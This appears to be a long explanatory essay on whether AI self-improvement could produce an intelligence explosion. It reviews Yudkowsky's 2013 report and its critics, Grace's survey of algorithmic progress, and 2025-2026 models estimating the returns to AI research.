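In the growth law, diluted effort means a low λ and harder ideas mean a high β. If AI researchers got in one another's way as much as people do, it wouldn't matter which explanation was right, because r is λ/β. It would matter if they avoided dilution entirely, which would make λ = 1. An r of a third could come from λ = 1 and β = 3, in which case avoiding dilution gains nothing. It could also come from λ = 0.3 and β = 0.9, in which case avoiding dilution raises r to 1.1. A lot therefore depends on the footnote, and Yudkowsky offered no measurement to support it.

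He thought that chips and science, like chess, showed the returns on different investments, and he warned against picking one curve and declaring that AI will follow it.

### Chollet's linear science

In *The Singularity is not coming*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2012) treated science's steady rate of progress as the general rule. The number of scientists doubled about every 50 years from 1500 to 1900, then grew about tenfold in 50 years, but Chollet judged that physics advanced no further between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940. He argued that discoveries within a field get exponentially harder, which cancels the exponential growth in effort and leaves linear progress.

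Chollet backed this up with a small simulation. A field contains 100 possible discoveries, each of which has a random impact and requires a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one at a time with 100 points of effort and choose whichever remaining discoveries give them the most impact. On average, the first researcher achieved 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet called this an exponential decline. He then assumed the same decline for an AI that researches AI, and found that it would stall unless people kept giving it exponentially more computing power.

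His figures of 801, 310 and 246 are much closer to a square-root law than to an exponential decline, though. If total impact grew as the square root of total effort, the figures would be 801, 332 and 255. An exponential decline that began with 801 and 310 would reach 120 next. Under the square-root law, exponentially growing effort brings exponential progress until the field runs low on discoveries. An AI with fixed hardware, whose speed grew in proportion to its accumulated discoveries, would progress at a steady rate until the same point.

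This is still not an explosion, because r is 0.5, so part of Chollet's scepticism holds. But the eventual halt follows from his assumption that the pool of discoveries is finite. He recognized that new paradigms add to the pool, but modelled those as finite too. He also told readers to treat the model as something from "a random blog".

### The 2017 exchange

Chollet returned to the subject in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, which added an argument about what intelligence is. Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

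Chollet argued that general intelligence does not exist, and that octopuses and people are each specialized in being what they are. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over every possible problem. Yudkowsky replied that problems with no pattern dominate that average, whereas the real world is full of patterns. A rule that always gives a coin a 73% chance of heads works well only for coins with that bias. A rule that estimates the chance from past tosses soon does nearly as well on those coins, and it also works on coins with any other bias. If heads comes up on every third toss, a person can do better still by noticing the pattern. In any world with patterns, some minds are more general than others, and people are general enough to function on the Moon.

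That deals with the theorem, but not with Chollet's weaker claim that a mind needs some experience of its surroundings. Yudkowsky accepted that claim but asked how much experience is needed, since "some" might mean three days rather than three decades.

Chollet also pointed to children who grow up without human contact and never develop normal intelligence. Yudkowsky compared this to the visual cortex, which needs light in childhood to develop properly. Evolution could rely on both light and other people being present, so we can't infer that most of what makes a mind intelligent is stored outside it.

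Chollet also argued that if brains determined what people can do, people with extreme IQs would solve the great open problems and take over the world. Yudkowsky answered that human brains barely differ from one another. Suppose a new mental faculty needed ten genes and half the population carried each one. About one person in a thousand would have all ten, too rarely for natural selection to favor those genes strongly. So geniuses don't have new mental machinery, and von Neumann's limits are little evidence of what a brain a hundred times the size of his could do. By Chollet's reasoning, the cleverest chimpanzee's failure to build rockets would show that no human could reach the Moon. I think this reply shows that human geniuses don't set a limit on what greater intelligence could do, but it isn't evidence that larger minds would bring large returns.

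Chollet also claimed that brains were never the bottleneck in designing AI, because our abilities lie mostly in shared tools and knowledge. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster while their computers stayed the same. He guessed that progress might speed up only 50-fold, because the researchers would have to wait for experiments. No evidence supports the figure of 50, but it is hard to believe that progress would not speed up at all.

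In the last dispute, Chollet wrote that self-improving systems, such as military empires and investors' fortunes, improve linearly or level off in practice because they run into bottlenecks and counter-reactions. Yudkowsky replied that world GDP has grown exponentially because people find ways around bottlenecks. GDP growth refutes the claim as Chollet stated it. But that growth also took a rapidly increasing research effort, and an AI improving itself would have to supply the increase.

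Yudkowsky "broadly" agreed that recent scientific progress had been linear. He blamed bureaucracies, and added that every new person has to learn everything from scratch, whereas software can be copied. The second reason is better, because a large population of AIs might need bureaucracies of its own.

### Thorstad's burden of proof

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) defines the hypothesis as the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and control humanity's future. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% annual growth, but only 17.9 months in Bostrom's model, which reaches infinity at 18 months.

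Thorstad considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, because rapid growth often levels off. For example, a well-known 1960 model of world population, fitted to past growth, predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026, but it is now a little over eight billion.

Diminishing returns are one of Thorstad's five reasons for doubting an intelligence explosion. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. US regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% while growth in crop yields fell by 15%, so each dollar bought about half as much growth. Thorstad sees no sign that improving AI would be an exception, and he considers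 the rising effort needed to sustain Moore's Law unsustainable.

The drug figures are an imperfect measure of how hard ideas are to find. Jack Scannell and colleagues, who compiled them, also blamed more cautious regulators and a habit of spending indiscriminately on research. A cleverer researcher might find better drugs but would still have to wait for clinical trials.

Thorstad then argues that Chalmers and Bostrom don't meet the burden of proof. Even if Chalmers's comparison of Turing with the average person shows large returns near the human level, it gives no reason to expect the same returns across many orders of magnitude. Bostrom's case depends on recalcitrance falling as the system gets more powerful. According to *Summary*, a digest of Thorstad's paper, Bostrom based this on intelligence doubling every 18 months, in line with hardware and software. Thorstad objects that intelligence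 has grown much more slowly than hardware, which suggests that recalcitrance has been rising. If intelligence had doubled every two years along with hardware, machines would have become 33 million times as intelligent in 50 years.

That is a strong objection to Bostrom's equation, and chess ratings fit it well. It is a weaker objection to the feedback loop, which could work by adding more copies of equally able AI researchers.

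*Rebooting the singularity*, a paper that answers recent philosophical critics, defends the more modest hypothesis that there will be a period of rapid technological progress once AI can contribute to AI research. This could transform the world without a thousandfold rise in anyone's intelligence, so defenders of the hypothesis can accept much of what Thorstad says. Another common reply is that growth can accelerate despite strongly diminishing returns if the gains lead to enough additional research, and the growth law supports this. Thorstad counts diminishing returns as one reason to start out sceptical and never calls them decisive. People who expect an explosion still have to show that the feedback is strong enough.

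### Researchers who improve

All these figures come from human researchers, whose brains changed little between 1971 and 2014. Cunningham and colleagues separate two feedback loops that were hard to tell apart in the earlier arguments. In the first, the current level of a technology makes the next improvement easier or harder to find. The strength of this loop is 1 − β, which can be estimated from Bloom and colleagues' figures. In the second, better technology increases the research effort, for instance by supplying more or better AI researchers. Progress accelerates by itself only if the two strengths add up to more than one.

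For chips, the first loop has a strength of about 0.8, so the second only needs to exceed 0.2. For the US economy, the first loop has a strength of about −2, so the second would have to exceed 3, meaning that a 1% improvement in technology would have to speed up research by more than 3%.

The second loop was partly present in the past. By 2013, the largest processors in one of Intel's main product lines had over two billion transistors, and engineers could not have designed them without computers. This lends some support to Chollet's view that the loop has long been running without an explosion. But design software took over only some of the work, and the people doing the rest thought no faster than before. Even if software had done half the work instantly, design would only have become twice as fast.

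So the human record helps estimate how much work lies ahead, but it does not set an upper limit on what improving researchers could achieve. If AI researchers matched people in ability but there were more of them, they would face the same difficulty curve and presumably duplicate each other's work as much as people do. If they were faster, they could finish the same work sooner, though they would still have to wait for things like experiments. If they were more able, they might need fewer attempts or find approaches that people miss. That gain can't be measured from the human record, because researchers' brains stayed the same throughout it. This is the Lucas critique again, and it weakens the case for confident pessimism as well as confident optimism.

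Yudkowsky's conclusion that an AI's growth curve should lie above the human one is reasonable for an AI that can do every part of the research. But growth on a higher curve can still slow down. If better researchers doubled the economy-wide r from a third to two thirds, each doubling of technology would still take longer than the last. The r for AI research matters most. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown.

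## What research did the report propose, and what became of it?

MIRI released the 93-page report on 29 April 2013. In its last dozen pages, Yudkowsky proposed making arguments over fossils, chess and chips more precise. He wanted everyone with a view on the intelligence explosion to write it down as a set of curves showing how much output each amount of investment brings, and then say which curves they think historical evidence already rules out.

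### From opinions to curves

Yudkowsky called a theory formal to the extent that people can work out what it predicts without arguing, even if they still argue about whether it is true. He mainly hoped that writing theories down formally would make weak assumptions easier to spot. He didn't expect it to end the dispute, since macroeconomists have many formal models and still disagree about which are roughly right.

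For example, someone might claim that intelligence grows only with the logarithm of brain size, so that each equal gain in intelligence requires a brain ten times as large. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so this claim implies that humans are less than one such gain ahead. Anyone who defends it has to explain how so small a gain enabled humans to land on the Moon.

The work would have three steps:

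1. Take one person's position at a time, write out its curves, and record which observations that person thinks exclude which possibilities.
2. Put all the positions into a common format, with a large table of which assumptions lead to which outcomes. Nobody judges yet who is right.
3. Build a model broad enough to contain something like the truth, give simpler curves more weight, update on history, and see what the surviving curves predict.

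In the third step, the model should keep every curve that fits the past, not just the best one, because nobody knows exactly how hard it was to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*. It should therefore give a suitably wide range of answers. Yudkowsky also suggested checking the model against Moore's Law, which was very steady. A model that could not reproduce even that much steadiness would be too vague.

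He expected a few crude yes-or-no answers at best. His own answer was that a hard takeoff would happen, because he thought history had ruled out most of the regular curves that don't lead to one. He had argued for this informally but did not write those curves down.

### Which questions were worth asking?

Yudkowsky valued an answer only if it could change what somebody does, and he wanted researchers to focus on questions they had some hope of answering. Everyone at MIRI wanted to know when an intelligence explosion would happen, but he saw no way to find out. Moravec had calculated that matching the human brain would take a hundred trillion operations a second. Computers that fast existed by 2008, several years earlier than Moravec predicted, but human-level AI did not appear. Yudkowsky and his colleague Carl Shulman had median estimates of the date that were 45 years apart.

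| Yudkowsky's view of the prospects | Questions |
|---|---|
| Important, with a reasonable chance of new information | Could an AI less intelligent than people start an explosion? How steep is the curve near human level? Will early growth be smooth or jerky? |
| He had an opinion, but a formal argument would help | Is human intelligence the limit? Does Good's argument work? Will one project pull ahead, or the whole economy? |
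| Important, but good data seemed unlikely | How long until general progress produces human-level AI? Are smarter researchers worth more than a thousand times the computing power? What would the last warning sign look like? |

The whole project would be at least the size of a PhD thesis. MIRI would pay for it only if the work seemed likely to settle its internal disagreements at a reasonable cost. Candidates needed some mathematical economics, or at least differential equations, and enough statistics to know the dangers of fitting many parameters to little data. They also had to guard against bias, including a wish for the result to be neutral. They did not need to have read anything about the intelligence explosion.

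Apart from persuading newcomers, MIRI had only a modest incentive to pay for this research. Yudkowsky wrote that a model predicting a hard takeoff would be of little use to him, because he already expected one and would not change his plans. He wrote that a model predicting the opposite would be extremely valuable, but admitted that he would probably expect to find a mistake in it.

### Grace's six domains

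The report led directly to one study, Katja Grace's survey of how fast algorithms improve, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*. Grace had helped Yudkowsky with his research, and MIRI published her survey about three months after the report. In a post of the same title announcing the survey, MIRI gave intelligence explosion microeconomics as the reason for collecting the data. Hanson saw an early draft through a private mailing list that MIRI had set up for researchers on the subject.

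In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) wanted to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of faster computers. Where nobody had run old and new programs on the same machine, she estimated the hardware's contribution and subtracted it from the total improvement.

Her most detailed data came from competitions in 2007, 2009 and 2011 between SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a long logical formula true. She found 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in two successive contests and that at least one program solved. For each problem, she divided the best later time by the best earlier time, and she averaged these ratios so that the slowest problems would not dominate the result. The average ratio was 0.65, so solving times fell by 35% in two years, or about 19% a year, which would halve them every 3.3 years. The organizers used the same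 hardware in 2007 and 2009 and newer machines in 2011, so a little of the later gain may come from hardware.

Problems that had taken more than 100 seconds improved by 24% a year, while those that had taken less than one second improved by only 9%. This suggests that progress on any one problem slows as solvers get better at it. Grace's summary gives the overall rate as 5% to 15% a year, which looks low because the averages in her tables run from 12% to 29%.

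| Field | Rate of progress | Contribution of better algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers | About 19% less time per year | Most or all of it |
| Chess | About 50 Elo points a year for four decades | About half |
| Go | About one stone of handicap a year for three decades | About half |
| Factoring large numbers | 5.5 more digits a year for two decades | Unclear, because the computing power used grew 10,000-fold |
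| Physics simulations | Exponential gains in speed | About half |
| Mixed integer programming (a method for planning and scheduling) | Speed roughly doubled every year | All of it, on fixed hardware |
| Machine learning | Steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy | Not separated |

Chess and Go count as one domain. Grace judged that algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as hardware overall, or between a third and a half of total progress. Improvement was mostly gradual on the scale of years. This is relevant to Yudkowsky's question about whether growth is smooth or jerky, but only for research done by people.

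She also checked whether chess programs had improved faster once their developers shared code, an observation that had moved Yudkowsky slightly towards Hanson's position. The programmer of Houdini, then the top-rated program, credited two open-source programs with much of its strength. But the ratings showed steady progress for decades, a jump in 2008 and then almost no improvement, so there was no recent acceleration that shared code could explain. Her data ended too early to settle the question. Stockfish, which is free and open source, made large gains over the following decade.

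The choice of fields is a weakness. A commenter on the announcement thought Grace had mostly picked problems with easily available data, "so as to start under the streetlight". Some of her sources also had reasons to choose impressive examples. For instance, the physics figures came from a report that seemed designed to win support for large simulations. Grace warned readers to treat many of the estimates as optimistic.

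The missing measure of research effort matters more for the intelligence explosion. Grace wanted to know how much improvement a year of an intelligent person's time brings, but she could find little data on who had worked on what, or for how long. Without that data, nobody can calculate r, the measure of returns in the growth law. A field that improves by 19% a year could have excellent returns if three people work on it, but poor returns if its workforce doubles every year.

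Two of her trends also changed soon afterwards, so even a careful record of past progress was a poor guide to the next few years. In 2013 the best Go programs played like strong amateurs, and by late 2017 AlphaGo Zero was far better than any human. Machine learning, where she reported the steepest slowdown, became the fastest-moving field. She had included an early sign of this, an email from the AI researcher Yann LeCun about a 2012 image-recognition contest in which Geoffrey Hinton's team had an error rate of 15% and everyone else had 25%.

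### Readers, and MIRI's change of plan

Yudkowsky hoped that economists would take up his questions, but the first public responses came from readers of his announcement on the forum LessWrong. Many were about style. One reader complained that the opening sentence explained how I. J. Good had anglicized his name, and another could not tell whether the report was meant for researchers or followers of a blog. A third thought a competent technical writer could turn the report into a publishable paper within a week.

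One reader pointed out that a series in the fizzle argument, log(w) + log(log(w)) + ..., does not converge. For w = 1,000, the fourth term is negative and the fifth is undefined. The September 2013 revision uses a different sequence, which converges. The same reader wanted more about computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. A long argument followed about whether designing proteins is too hard for any computer. Another reader proposed measuring how well minds combine by having teams of two, three and four rated chess players play many games. This would have been much better evidence than Kasparov's single game against the world.

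MIRI had already begun to move away from the subject. On 13 April 2013, 16 days before it released the report, MIRI (2013) announced that it would concentrate on the mathematics of "Friendly AI", meaning a self-improving AI that reliably keeps humane values. A cool reception for the report therefore can't explain the change. MIRI still valued research on how AI would develop, but few people could do it well, and academics tended to ignore it because it crosses several disciplines and relies on assumptions that many of them reject. By contrast, the mathematician Timothy Gowers had commented on one of MIRI's draft results within hours.

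Early the next year, MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014) credited Yudkowsky's report with making Grace's study possible but added that MIRI still had to commission the study. The reviewer thought it might take ten PhD theses' worth of work to find evidence that only doubled the odds on an important question about AI's future. The web page for Yudkowsky's report had received about 3,500 visits, not counting downloads of the report. "When Will AI Be Created?", an essay on the question that Yudkowsky considered out of reach, had received about 15,500 visits.

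MIRI completed its withdrawal with *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), under which it would finish a few pending projects of this kind and leave most of the rest to others, chiefly the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

### Which later work descends from the report?

Grace's study has the clearest link to later work. On 9 January 2015 she launched the blog of AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence about the arrival of human-level AI. AI Impacts later republished her findings, noting that machine learning had sped up since 2013. A 2020 forecast of AI timelines written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy used her halving times as one of its starting points. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2022), Thompson and Sherry cite her figures for SAT solvers and factoring as earlier work. They drew on 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers, partly because they thought previous claims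 rested on too little data or on narrow problems.

Open Philanthropy also published the first model that closely resembles Yudkowsky's third step, Tom Davidson's compute-centric model of 2023. Davidson estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. In the model, AI's abilities depend on "effective compute", which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. More spending, better chips and better algorithms all raise effective compute, and AI speeds up research on chips and algorithms as it takes over more of the work. Davidson ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities, including the returns to research, and his best guess for the transition was about three years. The model assumes that enough effective compute will produce full automation. Yudkowsky had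 criticized Moravec for a simpler version of this assumption, but Davidson treated the amount needed as very uncertain.

Other groups then took up research on returns. In 2024 Erdil and colleagues, who worked with Epoch AI, estimated r for chess programs, SAT solvers, linear programming and computer vision. Grace had covered all four but lacked a measure of research effort, which they added. They may have chosen these fields independently, since anyone looking for software with a long record of measured progress would probably choose similar ones. Davidson later co-wrote Forethought's 2025 analysis, an attempt to estimate whether returns to AI research are high enough for runaway progress.

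In 2026 Cunningham and colleagues, a group of mostly academic economists at the new Elasticity Institute, set out conditions for self-sustaining acceleration. They name two foundations for the economics of the subject: Davidson's model and a 2017 paper on AI and growth by Philippe Aghion and colleagues. They credit Yudkowsky's writings of 2001 and 2008 with popularizing, and perhaps inventing, the term "recursive self-improvement", but they do not name the 2013 report as a foundation. Economists did eventually take up the report's question, but judging by the documented record, they came to it mainly through growth theory.

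### Did anyone write down the curves?

Nobody seems to have published the first step for either Yudkowsky or Hanson, which was to show his curves alongside the observations he thought ruled out the alternatives. The second step, a table comparing all the positions, depended on the first. Later researchers built their own models instead. These partly meet the original aim, because anyone can see which assumptions produce an explosion and change them.

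Yudkowsky also wanted a model broad enough to include whatever curve turns out to be true. The standard equations are too narrow, because most make the rate of progress a power of the current level of technology, A, so growth faster than exponential always reaches infinity on some date. Ord points out that other curves grow faster than exponentially but never reach infinity. If dA/dt = A log A, for example, a technology level that starts at 2 reaches about 7 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. Most of the recent models also leave out smarter minds, a gap that Sandberg noticed in 2010 and that Yudkowsky wanted to fill.

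Yudkowsky and Hanson did worse at saying what would refute their own views. Yudkowsky described what the fossil record should have looked like if returns were diminishing, but this tested his opponents' view against evidence he already had. He did not commit to a future observation that would count decisively against a hard takeoff. Hanson said in 2011 that the dispute depended on how large the undiscovered insights into minds are, but he seems not to have said how large one would have to be to change his view.

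A commenter on *Examples of AI increasing AI progress* proposed a test. People who expect a slow transition predict that AI will help to improve AI while growth stays exponential. People who expect a fast one think either that or a takeoff could happen. So each time AI contributes to its own progress and no takeoff follows, the slow view should become more likely. If people who expect a fast transition had given a takeoff a 50% chance by then, for instance, the odds of their view should halve. This reasoning is correct, but it applies only to people who have said how capable an AI must be to start an explosion. Yudkowsky's median estimate was only that it would take much more than an improved compiler and significantly less than a fast, parallel von Neumann, so the lack of a takeoff early on is very weak evidence against his view.

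Some readers thought the framework too abstract to be useful. In a discussion of *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML*, one compared it to a "spherical cow", the physicists' joke about models that simplify away everything important. The reader saw no reason to expect one smooth curve from far below human ability to far above it, and thought returns might also differ between kinds of task. This is a strong objection to using any single value of k, the multiplication factor, but a weaker one to Yudkowsky's proposal, which allowed for many curves and listed the slope near human level as a separate question.

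But it does make the proposal much harder to carry out. Suppose each unit of improvement in a weak AI leads to only half a unit more. That figure might stay at a half however capable AI becomes, in which case self-improvement always slows to a halt. Or it might rise to one and a half near human level, in which case self-improvement eventually accelerates. Measurements of weak systems would look the same in both cases.

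## What do estimates of returns to AI research say?

Since 2025, several groups have tried to answer Yudkowsky's question by estimating the returns to AI research. Most start from r, the number of times a technology doubles each time the cumulative research behind it doubles. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson published their estimate through the research group Forethought in March 2025. They imagined AI that can do every task in AI research, running on a fixed stock of chips. If progress still accelerated, better software would be the only cause, so they called the result a software intelligence explosion. "Software" here covers everything apart from hardware, including training methods, data and prompting.

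### From computer vision to a range for r

Eth and Davidson first collected estimates of how fast AI software improves. By these estimates, the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard halved every 16 months, and for language models it halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. The price of running a language model of fixed ability halved every 3.6 months, though cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins explain part of that drop. They settled on an estimate that efficiency doubles about every six months.

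To estimate r, Eth and Davidson also needed the growth rate of research effort. They gave most weight to Erdil and colleagues' figure of 1.4 for computer vision, and added a rough estimate for algorithms of all kinds. The typical algorithm had improved by 28% a year on large problems, while the numbers of US programmers and computer science graduates had grown by about 7% a year, which suggests an r of 4. As Eth and Davidson acknowledged, this figure deserves little weight, because few of those programmers were trying to improve the algorithms in question.

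They then adjusted for what the data leave out. Techniques applied after training, such as fine-tuning, multiply the gains from better training and might double r. Better software not only reduces the compute needed for existing abilities but also gives models new ones, and counting these might double r again. The adjusted range was roughly 1 to 4. But researchers had made this progress while their supply of chips was growing, which let them run more experiments and try ideas that work only at larger scales. The estimate for a constant stock of chips was therefore lower, between 0.5 and 2.

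A range from half to double is centered on one in proportional terms, so the range alone hardly favors either outcome. Eth and Davidson called a software explosion "at least decently likely" if nobody acted to prevent it, but said they could not be confident either way.

They also showed that software could improve quickly even if progress fizzled. If the first doubling after full automation takes a month and r is 0.7, each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, yet software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. They thought this might roughly match the current yearly improvement in leading AI systems from chips, spending and software combined. If r is 3 instead, the next three doublings take 19, 12 and 7.6 days.

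### How fast and how far?

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, replaced the range with a series of explicit adjustments.

| Step | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also allows more capable models (doubled) | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after training (times 1.45) | 4 |
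| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No larger scales of hardware with their own easy gains (times 9/16) | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 (minus 0.5) | 1.2 |

Only the first figure comes from comparing research effort with progress. The doubling in the second row is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggested a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. Without the doubling, the final estimate would be about 0.6. Davidson and Houlden allowed for errors of this size by letting r vary from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives a nearly 60% chance that r exceeds one.

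Davidson and Houlden also had to estimate how fast software progress would be at the start. They assumed that AI would replace each human researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Five AI researchers gave answers implying that software progress would then go 10 to 28 times as fast, depending on how they were asked. Davidson and Houlden used a lower median of 8, partly because earlier AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

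Finally, they assumed that r would fall to zero as software approached the best that any algorithm could do. They placed that limit between 10^6 and 10^16 times the efficiency of the first fully automated system. Part of this room for improvement comes from comparing the system, which they supposed would take 10^28 operations to train, with a person, who learns with perhaps 10^24 in a lifetime. The rest comes from guesses about how far human learning is from ideal. They called the limit "a massive remaining uncertainty".

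Their simulations gave about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would happen within one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years would. A "year of progress" means a recent year's gains from chips and software combined. Software had supplied about half of those gains, so three years of progress from software alone requires about six years' worth of software improvements.

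The three-year result depends less on r than it seems. If software progress sped up eightfold and then accelerated no further, one year would bring eight years of software gains, or four years of total progress. At the median values, the feedback is weak. Each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last, and r drops below one about a sixth of the way to the limit. By contrast, ten years of progress in one year would require high returns that last, or a very large initial jump.

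Davidson and Houlden contrast their forecast with the 2013 report, which allowed for an explosion lasting seconds. They think progress averaged over a year could be more than ten times as fast as now, but not 30 times as fast without a fundamentally new kind of AI. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would last beyond a tenfold gain in efficiency.

### Three factors whose product must exceed one

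Both Forethought papers describe a world in which AI has taken over all the research. Cunningham and colleagues asked in September 2026 whether the present process, in which people still do much of the work, already sustains its own acceleration. Of the two feedback loops they separate, the direct one again has a strength of 1 − β. For AI, the second runs from better algorithms to more capable models, then to more research effort and back to better algorithms. If e is the response of research effort to capability and c is the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency, this loop has a strength of λ × e × c, and acceleration sustains itself when

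(1 − β) + λ × e × c > 1

Subtracting 1 − β from both sides and dividing by β gives

(λ/β) × e × c > 1

Cunningham and colleagues call the first factor, λ/β, the return to research, or r. They estimated it with the simpler of the two methods tried on Stockfish, dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort. One well-known estimate is that efficiency triples every year. Staff at the leading companies had grown two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips 3.3-fold, so they assumed that research effort tripled too. That makes r equal to 1, though the method is unreliable unless growth has been steady.

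They estimated c using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A model's score rises by about 4.5 points when its training compute doubles, or 6.5 points when compute grows by a factor of 2.718, the base of natural logarithms. They defined capability as the exponential of the score and assumed that doubling efficiency helps as much as doubling compute, so c is 6.5. Stretching the index would raise c and lower e by the same factor, which would leave their product, and therefore the answer, unchanged.

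They had almost no direct evidence for e, so they calculated how large it would have to be for the product 1 × e × 6.5 to exceed one. It would have to be above about 0.15, meaning that each extra point on the index must add about 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

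The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is ln(4)/16, or about 9% a point, which makes the product 0.56. For the product to reach one, staff would have had to become almost 12 times as productive over the same 16 points.

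A product of 0.56 still implies a large effect. Like a multiplication factor below one, it means the feedback amplifies improvement from outside but can't sustain improvement on its own. If all three factors in the product stayed constant, the feedback would eventually make algorithms improve about 2.3 times as fast as they would without it, since 1/(1 − 0.56) ≈ 2.3.

### Which inputs could change the answer?

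The result is sensitive to how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, and published estimates of that growth differ widely. The table shows how large e would have to be if one input changed and the others stayed the same. The last two alternatives are illustrations, not published estimates.

| Changed input | Value used | Alternative | Required gain in research effort per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 15% |
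| Yearly growth in efficiency | 3-fold | 10-fold | 7% |
| Yearly growth in efficiency | 3-fold | 1.5-fold | 42% |
| Yearly growth in research effort | 3-fold | 5-fold | 23% |
| Response of capability to efficiency | 6.5 | 3.25 | 31% |

The tenfold figure comes from a 2026 estimate that covers every stage of AI development, not only the main training run. If it is right and research effort only tripled, 9% is already enough to make the acceleration self-sustaining. So Cunningham and colleagues' negative answer depends on which published estimate they chose. The 1.5-fold figure is one study's estimate of progress in small models, and the same study found 2.5-fold progress in the largest models.

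Research effort may also have grown faster than they assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models had risen 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort lowers the return to research unless algorithms improve faster as well.

The 9% figure could be too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and labor is only one input to research. If labor counted for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labor productivity would raise total effort by 59%, or about 3% per point. The figure could also be too low, because it is an average over 16 points and the rate may have risen recently. If productivity had doubled over the last four points, the current figure would be 17%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect e to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more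 than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

They also describe a way to estimate e from company spending. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers by a measure of how well higher capability substitutes for more copies. In older data, that measure was between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, companies would have to spend about half their research budgets on running AI researchers to reach the threshold. At 0.15, even spending the entire budget this way would fall just short. No company has published the share it spends on running AI researchers.

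The value of c is based on the assumption that better algorithms help equally at every scale. But the study that found slower progress in small models attributes most past gains to methods that help mainly with large amounts of compute. If so, c would be lower when training compute stopped growing, and self-sustaining acceleration would be harder to reach. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found such methods because compute kept growing, and that if compute were fixed, they might look for methods that work well with the amount they had.

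### Narrow and broad capabilities

An AI could become very good at improving AI software without becoming as good at running a business or treating patients. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad ones, which affect the wider economy. The feedback loop in which AI improves AI software needs only narrow capabilities to continue.

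Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much they continue to benefit from better algorithms. Suppose the strengths of the direct loop and the loop through AI add up to 1.2, so algorithms improve at an accelerating rate. If every 1% gain in efficiency also reduced the response of broad capabilities to further gains by 0.3%, the total for broad capabilities would be 1.2 − 0.3, or 0.9, and their growth would slow down even as algorithmic progress kept accelerating.

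Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration limited to work that computers can easily check, including software and much of mathematics, is more likely in the near term than a general one. A program can immediately measure whether a change makes training faster, but it may take years to find out whether a business strategy was good. Narrow progress could still spread, for instance if an AI working only to raise benchmark scores discovered how to learn new skills from very few examples.

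Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence required ability across many domains, so an acceleration confined to a few domains would not be the explosion he had in mind. It could still be dangerous, because the checkable work includes writing software to attack computer systems.

### The weaker of two channels

A single number for AI progress also doesn't distinguish between having more AI researchers and having AI that can do more kinds of research. In the standard model, enough first-year computer science students could replace one of the field's best researchers. Tadepalli considered this implausible and, in October 2026, published a model that separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute.

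Neither channel can sustain acceleration alone. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks faster, but progress is limited by the tasks people still do. If only capability improves, the same compute has to cover more tasks, and the total supply of AI labor never grows. In the long run, the channel with the lower return therefore determines the rate of progress, and both returns must exceed one for acceleration to continue. In Cunningham and colleagues' formula, by contrast, a high value for one factor can make up for a low value of another. The two results are compatible over short periods, because even in Tadepalli's model progress at first depends on both channels.

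Tadepalli measured capability with tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half of the time. This horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli credits software with 46% of its growth. Tadepalli infers from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling would automate about 60% of the work still left to people. The resulting return is 3.45. But the estimate for long tasks relies on only 15 tasks, none longer than 18.5 hours, and real research projects last much longer.

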